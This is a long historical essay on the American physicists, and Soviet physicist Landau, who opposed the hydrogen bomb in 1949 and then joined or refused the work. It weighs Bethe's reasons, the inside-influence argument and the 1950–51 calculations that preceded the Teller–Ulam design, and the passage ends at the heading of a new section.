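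In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, asked whether the excuse works even if we judge acts by their consequences. Part of his answer concerns people who say that their own share is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week their consciences trouble them, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice one missing bean, yet they all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit has done his fraction of the total harm, however small his effect on any one bowl.

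Bethe told Rhodes that his own work on the bomb had not been critical, and most of the 51 scientists whom Teller credited could have said the same. If that excused each of them, nobody would be responsible for the bomb. But Glover's principle fits harms that come in degrees, such as hunger. Whether the device would explode at all was closer to a yes-or-no matter, so a small contribution may have made no difference to it. The date of the test was a matter of degree, and Bethe may have helped make it earlier.

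The bandit example does not settle the case in which a substitute would do exactly the same work. The direct results are then the same either way, so someone who judges by consequences has to look at side effects, such as the example a refusal sets. In 1950 these effects were probably larger for Bethe than for almost anyone else. Bradbury complained about his influence on other physicists, and the AEC's commissioners doubted whether enough scientists would take part. Newspapers also reported Bethe's refusal, whereas nobody would have noticed George's.

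### A force for disarmament

The two things Bethe told Edson are consistent. Another physicist might have done the same technical work without opposing the bomb as he did. Bethe later gave a general version of the influence argument, the claim that an opponent can do more good inside a project than outside it. Briggle quotes him, from a book by the physicist and historian Silvan Schweber, as saying, "By working on these weapons one earns the right to be heard." Bethe also told Weiner that scientists need an intimate knowledge of the technical problem to be effective in public policy, whether they advise the government or address the public.

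But Bethe already had access while he was refusing to work on the bomb. He was a consultant to Los Alamos, and in October 1949 he told the General Advisory Committee, unprompted, that the country should not build it. He also lobbied Henry Smyth of the AEC. Working on the bomb therefore gained him only more of a hearing, and he knew that people might still not listen to him on politics. He told Sherwin that Oppenheimer respected his scientific judgement but, he believed, had no particular interest in his political judgement.

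When Bethe joined, the opponents also lost one of their best-known speakers. He told Weiner that after the *Scientific American* article he made no further public statement on the issue in this period, although he thought he was still free to say in public that he disliked hydrogen bombs, because secrecy covered only the technical side.

An example with invented numbers shows how the balance could go either way. Suppose the project has a 60 per cent chance of success without Bethe and 62 per cent with him. Suppose the existence of a hydrogen bomb does 100 units of harm, and a limit on it, such as a test ban, would remove 25 of them. Suppose also that, if the bomb is built, his presence inside the project makes winning that limit 10 percentage points more likely than if he had stayed outside.

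His work then adds 2 units of expected harm (2 per cent of 100) and his influence removes 1.55 (62 per cent of 10 per cent of 25), so he should stay away, though only just. If his presence adds 20 points to the chance of a limit, his influence removes 3.1 units and he should join. But if his work also raises the project's chance of success by 5 points instead of 2, to 65 per cent, it adds 5 units of harm while his influence removes only 3.25, and he should stay away. To break even, he would need to add about 13 points to the chance of a limit if his work adds 2 points to the chance of success, and about 31 if it adds 5.

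Nobody in 1950 knew the bomb's chance of success or the chance of winning a limit on it. The General Advisory Committee had put the chance of success above even, and within months Ulam's results made it look much lower. After the breakthrough of 1951, the project was likely to succeed with or without Bethe, so he could do little harm except by bringing the bomb sooner. On these assumptions, the case for joining was better in 1951 than in 1950. The chance of winning a limit was much harder to estimate because it depended on Stalin, on the next president, and on whether officials who consulted a physicist about bombs would listen to him about treaties. Anyone who accepted the race argument would also have to count in favor of joining the harm of a Soviet monopoly that Bethe's work might prevent, which was a third unknown.

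### Schweber and his reviewers

Schweber's book on Oppenheimer and Bethe, *In the Shadow of the Bomb*, argues that Oppenheimer compromised his principles because he wanted to remain an insider, and then fell victim to other insiders. It treats Bethe as the steadier of the two. Some reviewers found this too kind. The New York Review of Books reviewer, who had spent nearly two years interviewing Bethe for a profile, thought Schweber's admiration for a living subject had inhibited a frank account. He wrote that Bethe "succumbed" when the new design looked workable, and that Bethe had regretted it ever since. A reviewer in American Scientist (2000) objected to casting Bethe as the outsider, since he had played a key role on Eisenhower's science advisory committee.

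The word "succumbed" suggests a pressure that none of Bethe's five reasons covers. He told Weiner that the mood at Los Alamos changed completely after the breakthrough. People had a definite job again and cooperated eagerly, much as they had during the war, and he remembered it as a great time. He did not offer this as a motive. But nearly everyone at the laboratory had been hostile to his views when he visited in April 1950, and good company and a problem that finally made sense may have drawn him in more than he noticed. In *Hans in War and Peace*, his friends Garwin and Gottfried (2005) described him as pulled between morality and pragmatism and wrote that he "would always be tormented by the H-bomb."

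According to the *American Scientist* reviewer, Schweber also attributed a general rule to Bethe, that each scientist is responsible for his own actions but scientists collectively have no right to refuse to work on weapons of mass destruction. Briggle explains that a profession that refused together would be making itself the sole judge of its actions, when elected representatives should decide. Bethe had also said that one man's refusal does not save the world. On these views, an individual refusal is useless and a collective one is improper, so scientists can affect a weapon only by giving advice, and the whole case for taking part depends on whether anyone listens.

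In 1995 Bethe called on scientists in all countries to "cease and desist" from work on nuclear weapons, and wrote that individuals could still influence events "by withholding their skills." The *American Scientist* reviewer thought this perhaps inconsistent. Bethe could answer that he had always judged weapons work by whether it was necessary, and that the end of the Cold War had removed the need for new weapons. That explains why he thought the work wrong in 1995, but not how withholding one's skills could be effective then if somebody else would have done the work in 1950. An appeal to every scientist at once avoids this problem because it includes the people who would otherwise do the work, but it asks for the joint refusal that he had earlier ruled out.

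## Which other physicists joined or stayed after opposing the bomb?

In December 1949 all eight signatories of the General Advisory Committee's October report stood by it, according to the *Notes for Chapter Eleven* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Gregg Herken's history of Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Teller. Some of them talked of resigning when Truman overruled them in 1950, but none did, and there was no joint refusal to work on the bomb. Fermi and Rabi, who had signed the minority annex, later worked on the bomb, and Oppenheimer, who had signed the majority annex, came to support the bomb's design.

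### Fermi and Rabi

Fermi's opposition in 1949 reversed a view he had held for more than two years. In February 1947 he had urged the committee to ask for work on the Super, and it overrode Oppenheimer's doubts. The next year, when Conant was uneasy about a step towards such weapons, Fermi answered that it was unwise "to remain in ignorance of the possibilities." In November 1949 Teller wrote to von Neumann that Fermi was "at least temporarily convinced" by the committee's reasoning, and Fermi's agreement did prove temporary.

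Fermi's term on the committee ended in the summer of 1950, and he went to Los Alamos that summer to work with Ulam on whether a fusion reaction could sustain itself in deuterium. Their results were discouraging. Galison and Bernstein quote no explanation from him. At the 1954 hearing (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002), Fermi recalled having wanted to outlaw the bomb "before it was born." On that view, the time to refuse passed when Truman ordered the work, and someone who had lost the argument could help without contradicting himself. But the annex had asked the President to invite other nations to join a pledge, and Truman never did. The Soviets had therefore not given the refusal that, by Fermi's own reasoning, would have justified an American bomb.

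He may also have thought that the project needed someone like him. In March 1947 he had told the committee that the Super needed a theorist as able as Teller "but with a high degree of pessimism" about it, and by 1950 he fitted that description. Galison and Bernstein also mention in passing that Fermi, who had left Fascist Italy in 1938, had an émigré's fears. A naturalised citizen might well have hesitated to stand aside from a President's programme, although Bethe and Weisskopf, who were also naturalised, both opposed it openly that winter.

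Rabi came to oppose the Super quickly. In October 1949, Lawrence and Alvarez told him about their plan for a reactor that could make tritium. Alvarez remembered him saying that it was good to see "the first team back in" after four years of playing with cyclotrons. Within three weeks, Rabi had signed the annex that called the Super evil.

Rabi later consulted for Project Matterhorn B, the hydrogen bomb group that John Wheeler set up at Princeton in the spring of 1951. Wheeler had found too few theorists willing to come to New Mexico, and he wrote to Lawrence, "I have decided to take the work to the men." Rabi lived in New York, so the Princeton location probably made it easier for him to help. In 1952 he succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman of the committee. In August 1953, after the Soviets tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion, he warned Strauss, by then chairman of the AEC,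 that they might equal or overtake the United States "in all too few years." He had no programme to offer, but thought the problem went beyond better weapons to policy.

In a 1984 interview that Brotherhood of the Bomb cites, Rabi agreed that he and Fermi had in effect proposed a verifiable ban on testing hydrogen bombs in their annex, and that they should have spelled it out more clearly. "It should have been many pages," he said. He seems to have thought the proposal was good and to have seen no reason why its failure should keep him away from the work.

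### Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer signed the statement that nobody should ever produce a Super, but he was less committed to it than Conant, who wrote it. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb, he preferred it to the minority statement partly because he thought Fermi and Rabi were interfering in the State Department's business by proposing an approach to Moscow. In 1957 he told an interviewer that going along with Conant had been a mistake. He had also planned to appeal directly to Truman, but gave up the idea after failing to persuade Acheson.

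On the day of Truman's announcement, Oppenheimer needed special encouragement to stay on as chairman of the advisory committee. Within weeks, supporters of the bomb also wanted him to help with recruiting. Teller asked him to tell the young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which Oppenheimer directed, how badly Los Alamos needed them. In March 1950 Bradbury, who wanted four of them, cabled an AEC official that "Oppie" had "so far been 'neutral'" and asked whether anyone could persuade him to do more. Bradbury argued that by accepting their positions, committee members had taken on a duty not to be neutral or apathetic about the AEC's programmes, whatever they felt personally. This is a serious argument about what insiders owe, but it treats advisers as if they were managers, when an adviser can judge a programme honestly without recruiting for it.

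It is hard to tell how neutral Oppenheimer was, because Bethe, the best witness, contradicted himself. Bethe testified in 1954 that after Truman's decision Oppenheimer "would never discuss any matters of policy with me," in strict obedience to a presidential directive. But on 14 February 1950, two weeks after the decision, Bethe had written to Weisskopf about a long talk with Oppenheimer, who agreed very much with what the opponents were doing. The letter deserves more trust, since Bethe wrote it at the time and to an ally, whereas in 1954 he was defending a friend. Ulam also recalled that Oppenheimer "seemed rather glad to learn of the difficulties" with the Super in 1950. Oppenheimer apparently hoped the bomb would fail, but when Wheeler asked him about starting a group at Princeton, he supported the plan and gave what Wheeler called "fatherly advice."

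The Teller–Ulam design changed Oppenheimer's attitude. At the June 1951 meeting that Oppenheimer hosted in Princeton, Teller insisted on presenting the new approach, and he later reported that Oppenheimer "warmly supported" it. Oppenheimer explained at the 1954 hearing that scientists build a thing once they find it "technically sweet", and leave the debate over its use until they have made it work. He added that he could hardly imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they learned by early 1951.

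Oppenheimer's account is hard to reconcile with the report he had signed. The majority had objected that the Super had no limit to its power and might become a weapon of genocide, and a working design made both worries more pressing. If a good design would have softened the report, either the moral argument had mattered less than the majority wrote, or Oppenheimer was slanting his account of the past. He had a motive to do so, because the AEC was accusing him of obstructing the bomb and admitting enthusiasm helped his defence. In 1952 he also joined a State Department panel that argued against holding the first full test, so he did not follow his own rule of arguing about a weapon only after its technical success.

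### Conant, DuBridge and Smyth

Conant, the most determined opponent on the committee, had written to Oppenheimer early in October 1949 that the country would build the Super "over my dead body". He never worked on it, but he remained one of the government's chief advisers on atomic weapons for nearly three more years. Staying on went against a standard he had set seven months before the October meeting. In a letter to Oppenheimer about the AEC's work in general, which Brotherhood of the Bomb quotes, he wrote that until the members were ready to resign in protest, "we are by our silence giving our blanket endorsement". Conant did object inside the committee, but Truman's order kept him from doing so in public, where an endorsement would matter most.

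Conant had a reason to stay, since he wanted larger conventional forces in Europe and feared that the Super would look like a cheap substitute for them. His standing was also useful to the Super's supporters. Bradbury believed that the Harvard theorist Julian Schwinger, who "won't come as things stand now," might change his mind if Conant indicated that it was appropriate. Galison and Bernstein do not say whether Conant ever did. When Conant's term ended in June 1952, he wrote in his diary of his long connection with "a bad business now threatening to become really bad!!"

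Lee DuBridge, a physicist and president of the California Institute of Technology, left the committee on the same day. His objections were as much economic as moral. In a December 1949 letter to Lilienthal, he estimated that about thirty atomic bombs would do as well as one Super against any realistic target. One Super would use the fissionable material of four atomic bombs, and the reactor time for its tritium could have produced four more. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed. To those who saw no moral difference between the weapons, he replied by asking, if the country's position was already bad, "why not make it better rather than worse?" Because his case against the Super was partly a case for atomic bombs, he could keep advising the AEC without much difficulty.

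Henry Smyth, the physicist among the AEC's commissioners, changed his position before Truman decided. In November 1949, Strauss gave him a sheet of questions. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could presumably build a Super and might well try. When asked whether the United States could then afford to be without one, he wrote "I don't know," and asked whether it could afford an international situation for which it was partly responsible. But on 27 January 1950, he implied to the congressional committee on atomic energy that he might now support the bomb.

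Smyth's formal opinion in November had left room for this by recognising that events might force a second look. By late January, though, only the politics had changed, with the Joint Chiefs pressing harder and senators speaking out. There had been no major event, as the AEC had not yet heard of Fuchs's confession and the Korean War was five months away. By March Bradbury was asking Smyth to obtain "very very high level encouragement" for Wheeler and Teller, by which he meant a word from Truman. In September 1952, while others were trying to postpone the first test, Smyth was sketching ways to exploit it psychologically. As a commissioner he shared responsibility for carrying out the President's order, so he could hardly stay neutral as Oppenheimer did.

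### Ulam, who had no objection

Stanislaw Ulam, who helped invent the design that made the bomb practicable, had never opposed it on moral grounds. In the memoir that Galison and Bernstein quote, he wrote that he did not think it immoral to calculate physical phenomena. He argued that even simple mathematics can be used for terrible ends, yet nobody concludes that calculus is bad. He did think people should not start projects that might lead to horrible results, but once such a possibility existed, he thought it better to find out whether it was real.

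Ulam thought it conceited to suppose that "if you yourself won't work on it, it can't be done at all," and he expected the Russians to build the bomb in any case. Bethe gave the same two reasons, but they would apply equally to someone without qualms about the bomb, so they cannot by themselves explain why an opponent would join. Bethe also hoped to prove the bomb impossible, which would motivate only someone who disliked it.

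Ulam's most distinctive argument was that the matter was safer with scientists, who were used to objective judgement, than with "demagogues or jingoists" or well-meaning politicians who did not understand the technical side. He had a good case when the question was whether a design would work. Washington got bad news from his own calculations, which Teller was reluctant to accept, and Ulam recalled that they once drove Teller to tears. But scientists never had the power to decide whether to build the bomb or use it. Truman had decided to build it against the advice of nearly all his official scientific advisers.

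### Two who refused

Victor Weisskopf, who had helped talk Bethe out of the work in 1949, did not join. In March 1950, after reading Bethe's article against the bomb before it was published, Weisskopf thanked him for the effort, which he knew had taken "work, time, nerves, mental stability". By March 1950, Bradbury was describing Richard Feynman, a young theorist at the wartime laboratory, as "pretty definitely 'no'".

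A year later Wheeler, Feynman's former teacher, tried again. He put the chance of war by September 1951 at 40 per cent or more, and asked Feynman to consider giving up a planned year in Brazil if the emergency became acute. He mocked the "hair-shirt philosophy" of nuclear physicists who thought they must drop their subject in wartime and advise generals on tactics. That advice, he argued, might gain the country a factor of two, while thermonuclear work offered factors of five and twenty. He told Feynman he would make more difference at Princeton than anywhere else in the country. Feynman declined, and Galison and Bernstein give no reason.

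Weisskopf and Feynman lived through the same Soviet test, spy scandal and war as Bethe and Fermi, but they may not have seen the new design. Bethe, Fermi and Oppenheimer were at the June 1951 meeting, while Galison and Bernstein do not name Weisskopf or Feynman among the participants. Only people with clearance to see a secret design can find it "technically sweet," so those who had kept a consultancy or an advisory seat faced a temptation that outsiders did not.

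### Landau, who could not safely refuse

Physicists who disliked the work had far more to fear in the Soviet Union. Lev Landau, the country's leading theorist, spent a year in prison in 1938 and 1939 on political charges and got out only after the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa vouched for him. After the war he led a group in Moscow that did the numerical calculations for the Soviet atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. He was a Jew with a prison record at a time when Stalin's police were persecuting Jews, and he regarded the work as protection. He did what the project required and resisted attempts to give him more. After Stalin died in March 1953, he told his younger colleague Isaak Khalatnikov that he was no longer afraid and would do no more of the work. Khalatnikov took over the calculations.

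Stalin's death also led Marshall Rosenbluth, a former student of Teller's who had never opposed the bomb, to leave weapons work. In the Nuclear Museum's *Marshall Rosenbluth’s Interview*, he said he had gone to Los Alamos in 1950 because he thought Fuchs must have told the Soviets about the American work, and because he feared what Stalin would do if he had the bomb first. "Then sort of when Stalin died, I got out of the business," he said. He turned to other research at the laboratory.

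In 1950, no American who refused to work on the bomb faced a threat comparable to Landau's, though opponents did suffer professionally. Wendell Latimer, a Berkeley chemist who supported the bomb, told the FBI that he had helped defeat Conant for the presidency of the National Academy of Sciences because he thought Conant was under Oppenheimer's influence. The Americans who joined could have stayed at their universities, so they needed the arguments about influence and about who else would do the work in a way that Landau, who was protecting his liberty and perhaps his life, did not.

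### The five stages

Galison and Bernstein follow these scientists through five stages from 1942 to 1954 and find that their reversals, which look erratic individually, form a pattern when matched with outside events. The clearest example is the panel of four physicists who advised the Secretary of War in 1945: Fermi, Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who had run the wartime atomic laboratory in Chicago.

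| Stage | What had changed | Fermi | Oppenheimer | Lawrence | Compton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 to August 1945 | Wartime project | for | for | for | for |
| August 1945 to early 1947 | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | against | against | against | against |
| Early 1947 to August 1949 | Failure of talks on international control | for | reluctantly for | paid it little attention | for |
| August 1949 to mid-1950 | First Soviet atomic bomb | against, on conditions | against | for | for |
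| From mid-1950 | Korean War, then the Teller–Ulam design | worked on it | supported the new design | for | for, but asked for a halt to tests in 1954 |

In June 1945 the four ranked thermonuclear weapons first among the developments they recommended. By late September, after Hiroshima, Compton wrote on their behalf that they would "prefer defeat in war" to a victory won with such a bomb. Within about three years, Compton wanted the United States to have it first. Relations with the Soviet Union had changed a great deal in that time, while the physics of the Super and the number of people it would kill had changed little.

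The physicists changed their minds in clusters. If each had been working out a private moral conviction, the changes should have been scattered over time, so it is hard to explain any one man's choice purely by his conscience. Bethe's change belongs to the last cluster, and Galison and Bernstein suggest that it "may be representative of many". His stated reasons may all be true, but they leave out whatever was moving his colleagues in the same direction in the same months.

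The stages explain when opinions changed better than they explain which way they changed. The Soviet test of 1949 split the panel evenly, with Lawrence and Compton moving towards the bomb and Fermi and Oppenheimer remaining against it. The Korean War led Bethe to join the effort, but not Weisskopf or Feynman. The stages also fit the changes more closely than they would if they had been drawn in advance, because the two historians already knew when opinions had shifted when they chose the boundaries.

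A change of mind after an outside event does not show that a conviction was weak. Some of these men had said beforehand what would change their minds, or had at least left the question open. Bethe had named a war. Fermi and Rabi had made American restraint depend on other countries, and both worked on the bomb. Galison and Bernstein name none of the six who signed the unconditional annex as having worked on the bomb, although Oppenheimer backed the design. The comparison is slight evidence, because Oppenheimer was the only nuclear theorist among the six and Los Alamos had less use for the others. Still, it suggests checking whether the conditions a physicist attached to his refusal were met. Bethe's war had broken out by the time he went to Los Alamos, but nobody had asked Moscow for the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted.

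## Could a physicist inside the project have proved the bomb impossible?

Bethe and Fermi both went to Los Alamos in the summer of 1950, when the laboratory was already learning that the classical Super might not work. Bethe hoped to go further and prove that nobody could build any hydrogen bomb. For several months the evidence increasingly pointed that way, but in early 1951 Teller and Ulam found a different design.

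### The calculations of 1950

The campaign for the Super in the autumn of 1949 relied on assumptions that Teller's group had made by 1946. Bethe (1952) listed them in *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*. The two most important were that a modest amount of tritium would be enough to ignite the deuterium, and that the deuterium would then go on burning by itself.

Early in 1950 Ulam checked the tritium estimate on his own initiative, with one assistant, Cornelius Everett, and no high-speed computer. They found that igniting the deuterium would take far more tritium than Teller's group had supposed. Other members of the Theoretical Division confirmed this with more thorough calculations. Early results from ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, seemed to favour Teller, but the complete results vindicated Ulam, according to Time's *The Work of Many Men*, which summarized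 the history Teller published in 1955.

Tritium and plutonium came from the same reactors, so making more tritium meant making fewer atomic bombs. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, told the congressional committee that making one Super might mean giving up 100 or 150 atomic bombs. A year earlier, DuBridge had estimated about eight. DuBridge had also thought that thirty atomic bombs could do the work of one Super, so by Dean's estimate the classical Super would have been a poor use of the reactors even if it had worked.

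That summer Fermi and Ulam asked whether the deuterium would keep burning if something ignited it. They estimated that it would lose heat faster than the reactions could supply it, so the burning would probably die out. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, report that the two men stated this cautiously, adding that the prospects would improve if the reactions went two or three times faster than measurements indicated. New measurements in 1951 showed that the reactions were even slower than previously measured.

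At the GAC's meeting in late October 1950, Teller argued that better data might rescue the design, and Fermi replied that the data would probably confirm the bad news. Fitzpatrick's *Igniting the Light Elements* (1999), a history based on the Los Alamos archives, quotes Teller telling the committee that there had been "great progress in showing lack of knowledge." Two weeks later Bradbury told the AEC that practical success looked distant "without new and presently unforeseen conceptions." A panel that Oppenheimer chaired that winter thought the bomb unlikely within five years. One member, Luis Alvarez, was among the weapon's keenest supporters, though he later claimed that Oppenheimer had duped him. Bethe recalled that between October and January Teller was "desperate" and proposed complicated schemes, none very promising.

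Bethe wrote in his memorandum that these results "would have led nearly every scientist to give up". He was writing with hindsight, and he had reasons to make the later success look lucky. But Bradbury and the GAC were just as gloomy at the time, so Bethe's hope in 1950 was reasonable.

The refutation owed little to anyone's opposition to the bomb. Ulam, who began it, had no moral objection, and he had started before Bethe arrived. It could also have come sooner. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the laboratory could have done the calculations earlier, because the data already existed. The physicist Richard Garwin told them much the same about the 1951 measurements, and suspected that some people, perhaps including Teller, "were happier thinking of optimistic cross-sections". (A cross-section measures how readily two nuclei react.)

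An earlier refutation might have helped the opponents much more. If Ulam had finished his calculations by October 1949, the GAC could hardly have given the Super a better than even chance, and its members would have had an argument that did not depend on morality. The April 1946 conference on the Super, which Bethe did not attend, had left the mistaken assumptions uncorrected.

By the summer of 1950 the government had committed itself to the hydrogen bomb. Truman approved money for two new reactors in June and three more by October, according to Fitzpatrick, while the case for the weapon they were meant to supply was falling apart. Los Alamos kept preparing a fusion experiment for the spring of 1951. Its physicists expected it to succeed but thought it irrelevant because it would not show how to make the Super work.

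### The new design and the Princeton meeting

Ulam had the first part of the new idea in December 1950, while thinking about how to use fissionable material more efficiently in ordinary atomic bombs. Early in 1951 he took it to Teller, who modified it and combined it with his own work. Their joint report is dated 9 March. Within a month Teller had thought of a second part, which his colleague Frederic de Hoffmann checked. In the new design, the fission bomb still set off the fusion fuel, but its energy reached the fuel in a different way, and the design got round the tritium shortage.

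Ulam and Fermi's 1950 results about the classical Super still held, but they no longer mattered. When Bethe visited Los Alamos in early June, everybody in the Theoretical Division was talking about the new concept. Ford writes that between mid-1950 and late 1952 the bomb "went from dubious to likely to certain."

The project's leaders met at Princeton from 16 to 18 June. All five AEC commissioners came, with five of the nine members of the GAC and a large group from Los Alamos. Bethe had started work hoping to prove the bomb impossible, but in the 1982 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he recalled that he gave the main presentation of the new design that made it possible, and that Teller then added details. Teller had asked him to do it, thinking that Oppenheimer, Rabi and a few others would find it more convincing from Bethe. This does not quite match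 the story that Teller was left off the list of speakers and had to insist on being heard. Both accounts may be true, since Bethe wrote in 1954 that several people had explained the method.

Bethe wrote a year later that the meeting unanimously favoured "active and rapid pursuit" of the new design, with a test once it was clear what to test. The GAC's minutes, which Galison and Bernstein quote, are less enthusiastic, describing the idea as "a certainly interesting, possibly encouraging line of attack" that could lead to a test within a year. Nobody at Princeton knew that the design would work, but the participants now had a programme they thought worth supporting.

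### Why refuting one design was not enough

Bethe needed a proof that covered every possible design, including those nobody had thought of. Conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion machine, but no such law forbade a hydrogen bomb. Bethe had shown that fusion powers the stars, and he wrote in his memorandum that nobody had seriously doubted that deuterium and tritium would burn together. The open question was whether engineers could produce this reaction on earth at a tolerable cost, and a physicist could settle that only for the designs he examined.

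Los Alamos already knew of one other arrangement, the Alarm Clock, which Teller had proposed in August 1946. A year later he wrote a very pessimistic report on it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a device that Bethe later described as being of the same type. In his 1993 interview with Richard Rhodes, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Bethe discussed a claim by Yulii Khariton, a leader of the Soviet programme, that the device had released energy equal to 400 kilotons of TNT, about twenty times the yield of an American bomb of 1946. Bethe did not know how the Soviets had done it, and said of the Americans, "Certainly, we could not have done it at that time." American physicists had concluded that the Alarm Clock was impractical, and they were wrong about what another team could achieve.

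Nobody strictly disproved even the classical Super. Fermi and Ulam's calculation was approximate, and Bethe wrote in 1952 that only a full machine calculation could settle the matter. The laboratory had finished most of the mathematics for such a calculation by December 1949. But when adequate computers became available in mid-1952, the most advanced were being used for the new design. Hirsch and Mathews understood that a detailed calculation many years later found self-sustaining burning marginally possible, though it did not solve the problem of ignition. When Bethe was asked in 1993 why the laboratory had stayed with the classical Super for so long, he replied that nobody had proved it dead and nobody had a better idea.

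Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in early 1950 the classical Super had a 40 per cent chance of working, and that if it failed there was a one-in-three chance that somebody would find another design that worked. The bomb's overall chance was then 40 per cent plus a third of the remaining 60 per cent, or 60 per cent. A conclusive refutation of the classical Super would have lowered this to 33 per cent. Someone who dreaded the bomb would have been right to want that, but it would have fallen far short of proving the bomb impossible.

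The example assumes that a refutation would not affect the search for other designs, but it probably would. If the government had an even chance of closing the programme after the refutation, the chance of a bomb would fall to about 17 per cent. If the refutation instead made the physicists look harder and raised the chance of finding another design to one in two, the chance of a bomb would be 50 per cent, not much below the original figure.

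People close to the project thought discouraging results could either end it or spur new ideas. Teller told a congressional aide in August 1951 that he had suspected Los Alamos of wanting to use a failure of the classical model as an excuse for abandoning the whole programme. Scientists could not prove the bomb impossible, so Bethe's best hope may have been that enough discouraging results would persuade the laboratory to give up. But Bethe also thought that Teller's despair in the winter of 1950 had driven him to an invention "that even he might not have made under calmer conditions."

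### A proof that the Soviets had not seen

Bethe had expected a proof to make both sides safer. The physics would have been the same in Moscow, but that safety depended on the Soviets knowing and believing the result, and on the Americans knowing that the Soviets did.

The calculations were secret, and officials would have had a reason to keep them secret, because a rival who did not know that the classical Super was hopeless might spend years on it. Bethe reasoned similarly in a letter he sent with his 1952 memorandum, quoted by Hirsch and Mathews. He wrote that if the Soviets had followed what Fuchs told them in 1946, "we can only be happy," since they would have wasted much effort. By then the Americans had a better design, so Bethe was no longer hoping that neither side could build the weapon. But an official who received a disproof in 1950 could have reasoned the same way.

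A rival who kept searching might also have found another design, as Teller did. In the numerical example, suppose that the classical Super cannot work and that each country has an independent one-in-three chance of finding another design. The chance that neither succeeds is four in nine, so the chance that at least one gets the bomb is about 56 per cent. Bethe thought the worst outcome was for only the Soviets to have the weapon, and a secret American proof would not have ruled that out. It might have made that outcome more likely, if the Americans had stopped looking and the Soviets had not.

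Publishing the proof would have removed the secrecy, but the Soviets might not have believed it. Rhodes told Bethe that, according to Khariton, the Soviet team decided to copy the American atomic bomb only in 1948, after its own work had convinced it that the information from its spy Fuchs was not disinformation. Sakharov thought that a simple American proposal that neither country build the hydrogen bomb would have failed, and Bethe thought he might be right because the Soviets would have doubted American good faith. Soviet physicists would have had to check a published proof for themselves, and those able to check it were also the best placed to find a way round it.

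News of success travels much more easily. Bethe told Martin Sherwin that merely knowing the Americans had made the weapon would have helped the Soviets. A test is hard to hide, and rivals who learn of one know that a solution exists. Silence from Los Alamos could have meant that the Americans had given up or that they were close to success, and a cautious Soviet government would have had to assume they were close.

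### How the sceptics helped the project

Ulam's and Fermi's calculations undermined the classical Super but probably spared Los Alamos an expensive failure. The laboratory had been planning to follow its 1951 experiments with a full-scale test of the Super, which would have required great quantities of tritium. By November 1950 Bradbury expected no such test before 1954. Ulam, who had done more than anyone to discredit the classical Super, then supplied an essential part of the design that replaced it.

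Anyone trying to prove that a weapon cannot work has to look for the best ways of making it work, and the opponents did this too. Fitzpatrick found that in 1950 Bethe and Fermi, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb a year earlier, both raised an idea that later became central to the successful design, Bethe at a laboratory committee and Fermi at the GAC's autumn meeting. Teller, the bomb's chief advocate, dismissed it and looked elsewhere. Neither Bethe nor Fermi had invented the bomb, since the idea was useless until someone saw how to carry it out, and Bethe said in 1993 that nobody had done so in 1950.

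Sceptics were useful after the breakthrough as well. In September 1951 Teller wanted to hold the full test four to six months before the November 1952 date that Los Alamos proposed. In March 1952, while Bethe was at the laboratory, an unforeseen difficulty forced a major redesign, just in time for a November test. Bethe argued in his memorandum that on Teller's schedule the redesign would have been impossible and the test "would very probably have failed." He was defending the laboratory against Teller, so he had reason to stress the point, but the November test did succeed.

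In 1947 Fermi asked for a pessimistic theorist to work on the Super, and the pessimists of 1950 found errors that the enthusiasts had missed for four years. Lewis Strauss was therefore mistaken about the calculations when he complained in early 1951 that relying on Oppenheimer and his associates was like giving a campaign to a commander who did not want to fight. But an opponent of the bomb who did honest work could not ensure that it helped only his own side. One who cared only about delay might have done better to stay at his university and leave Teller's mistakes uncorrected, though in this case Ulam would have found them without him.

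### An accident or a natural outgrowth?

Whether Bethe's hope was unlucky or mistaken from the start depends partly on how surprising the new design was. In the 1952 memorandum, he called its invention "largely accidental" and named three steps that had to coincide: the laboratory chose one particular device over two others for its 1951 experiment, Teller made a bold extrapolation from it, and Ulam had his idea at the right time. Bethe wrote that a thorough investigation could have missed any of these steps. At the Oppenheimer hearing in 1954, he called the result "a stroke of genius" that nobody could have planned for.

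Teller disagreed. In a reply of August 1952, which Fitzpatrick quotes, he called the key element of the design "important but not unique" and said that physicists had stated its main principle at a conference in the spring of 1946. On his view, the design grew naturally out of ideas that Los Alamos had had for five years and neglected.

Bethe's and Teller's accounts each supported their author's side of a quarrel about the past. If the invention was an accident, harder work would not have produced it sooner, so Los Alamos had lost no time between 1946 and 1951. The GAC had then been right to doubt the Super, and what Fuchs gave the Soviets led nowhere. Bethe had friends to defend on all these points, and this account also made his own hope of a disproof look more sensible. If the invention was a natural outgrowth of earlier work, the country had wasted years, and the Soviets, who had Fuchs's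 report of the 1946 conference, might be ahead. In his reply, Teller complained that work had gone too slowly for seven years, and he hoped that the new laboratory at Livermore, for which he had campaigned, would correct this.

Teller had to play down his own originality to make this argument in 1952. He later used a similar argument against Ulam. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026) describes his 1955 account as quite generous to Ulam, but in his memoirs Teller called Ulam's suggestion "far from original" because various people had proposed something like it. According to the article, this is partly true, but Teller left out what was new in Ulam's version.

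The evidence from 1950 favours Bethe's main point, that the design did not follow naturally from the discussions of 1946. Teller knew those discussions better than anybody and was desperate for a solution, yet he dismissed the central idea when Fermi raised it in the autumn of 1950. Teller was right that the idea was old, as Bethe conceded in 1993 when he said that people had known it would be useful and that the Alarm Clock was based on it. A careful sceptic in 1950 could not have foreseen the Teller–Ulam design, but he could have noticed a promising idea in the laboratory's files that no calculation about the classical Super had ruled out.

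## Did the opponents inside the project restrain it?

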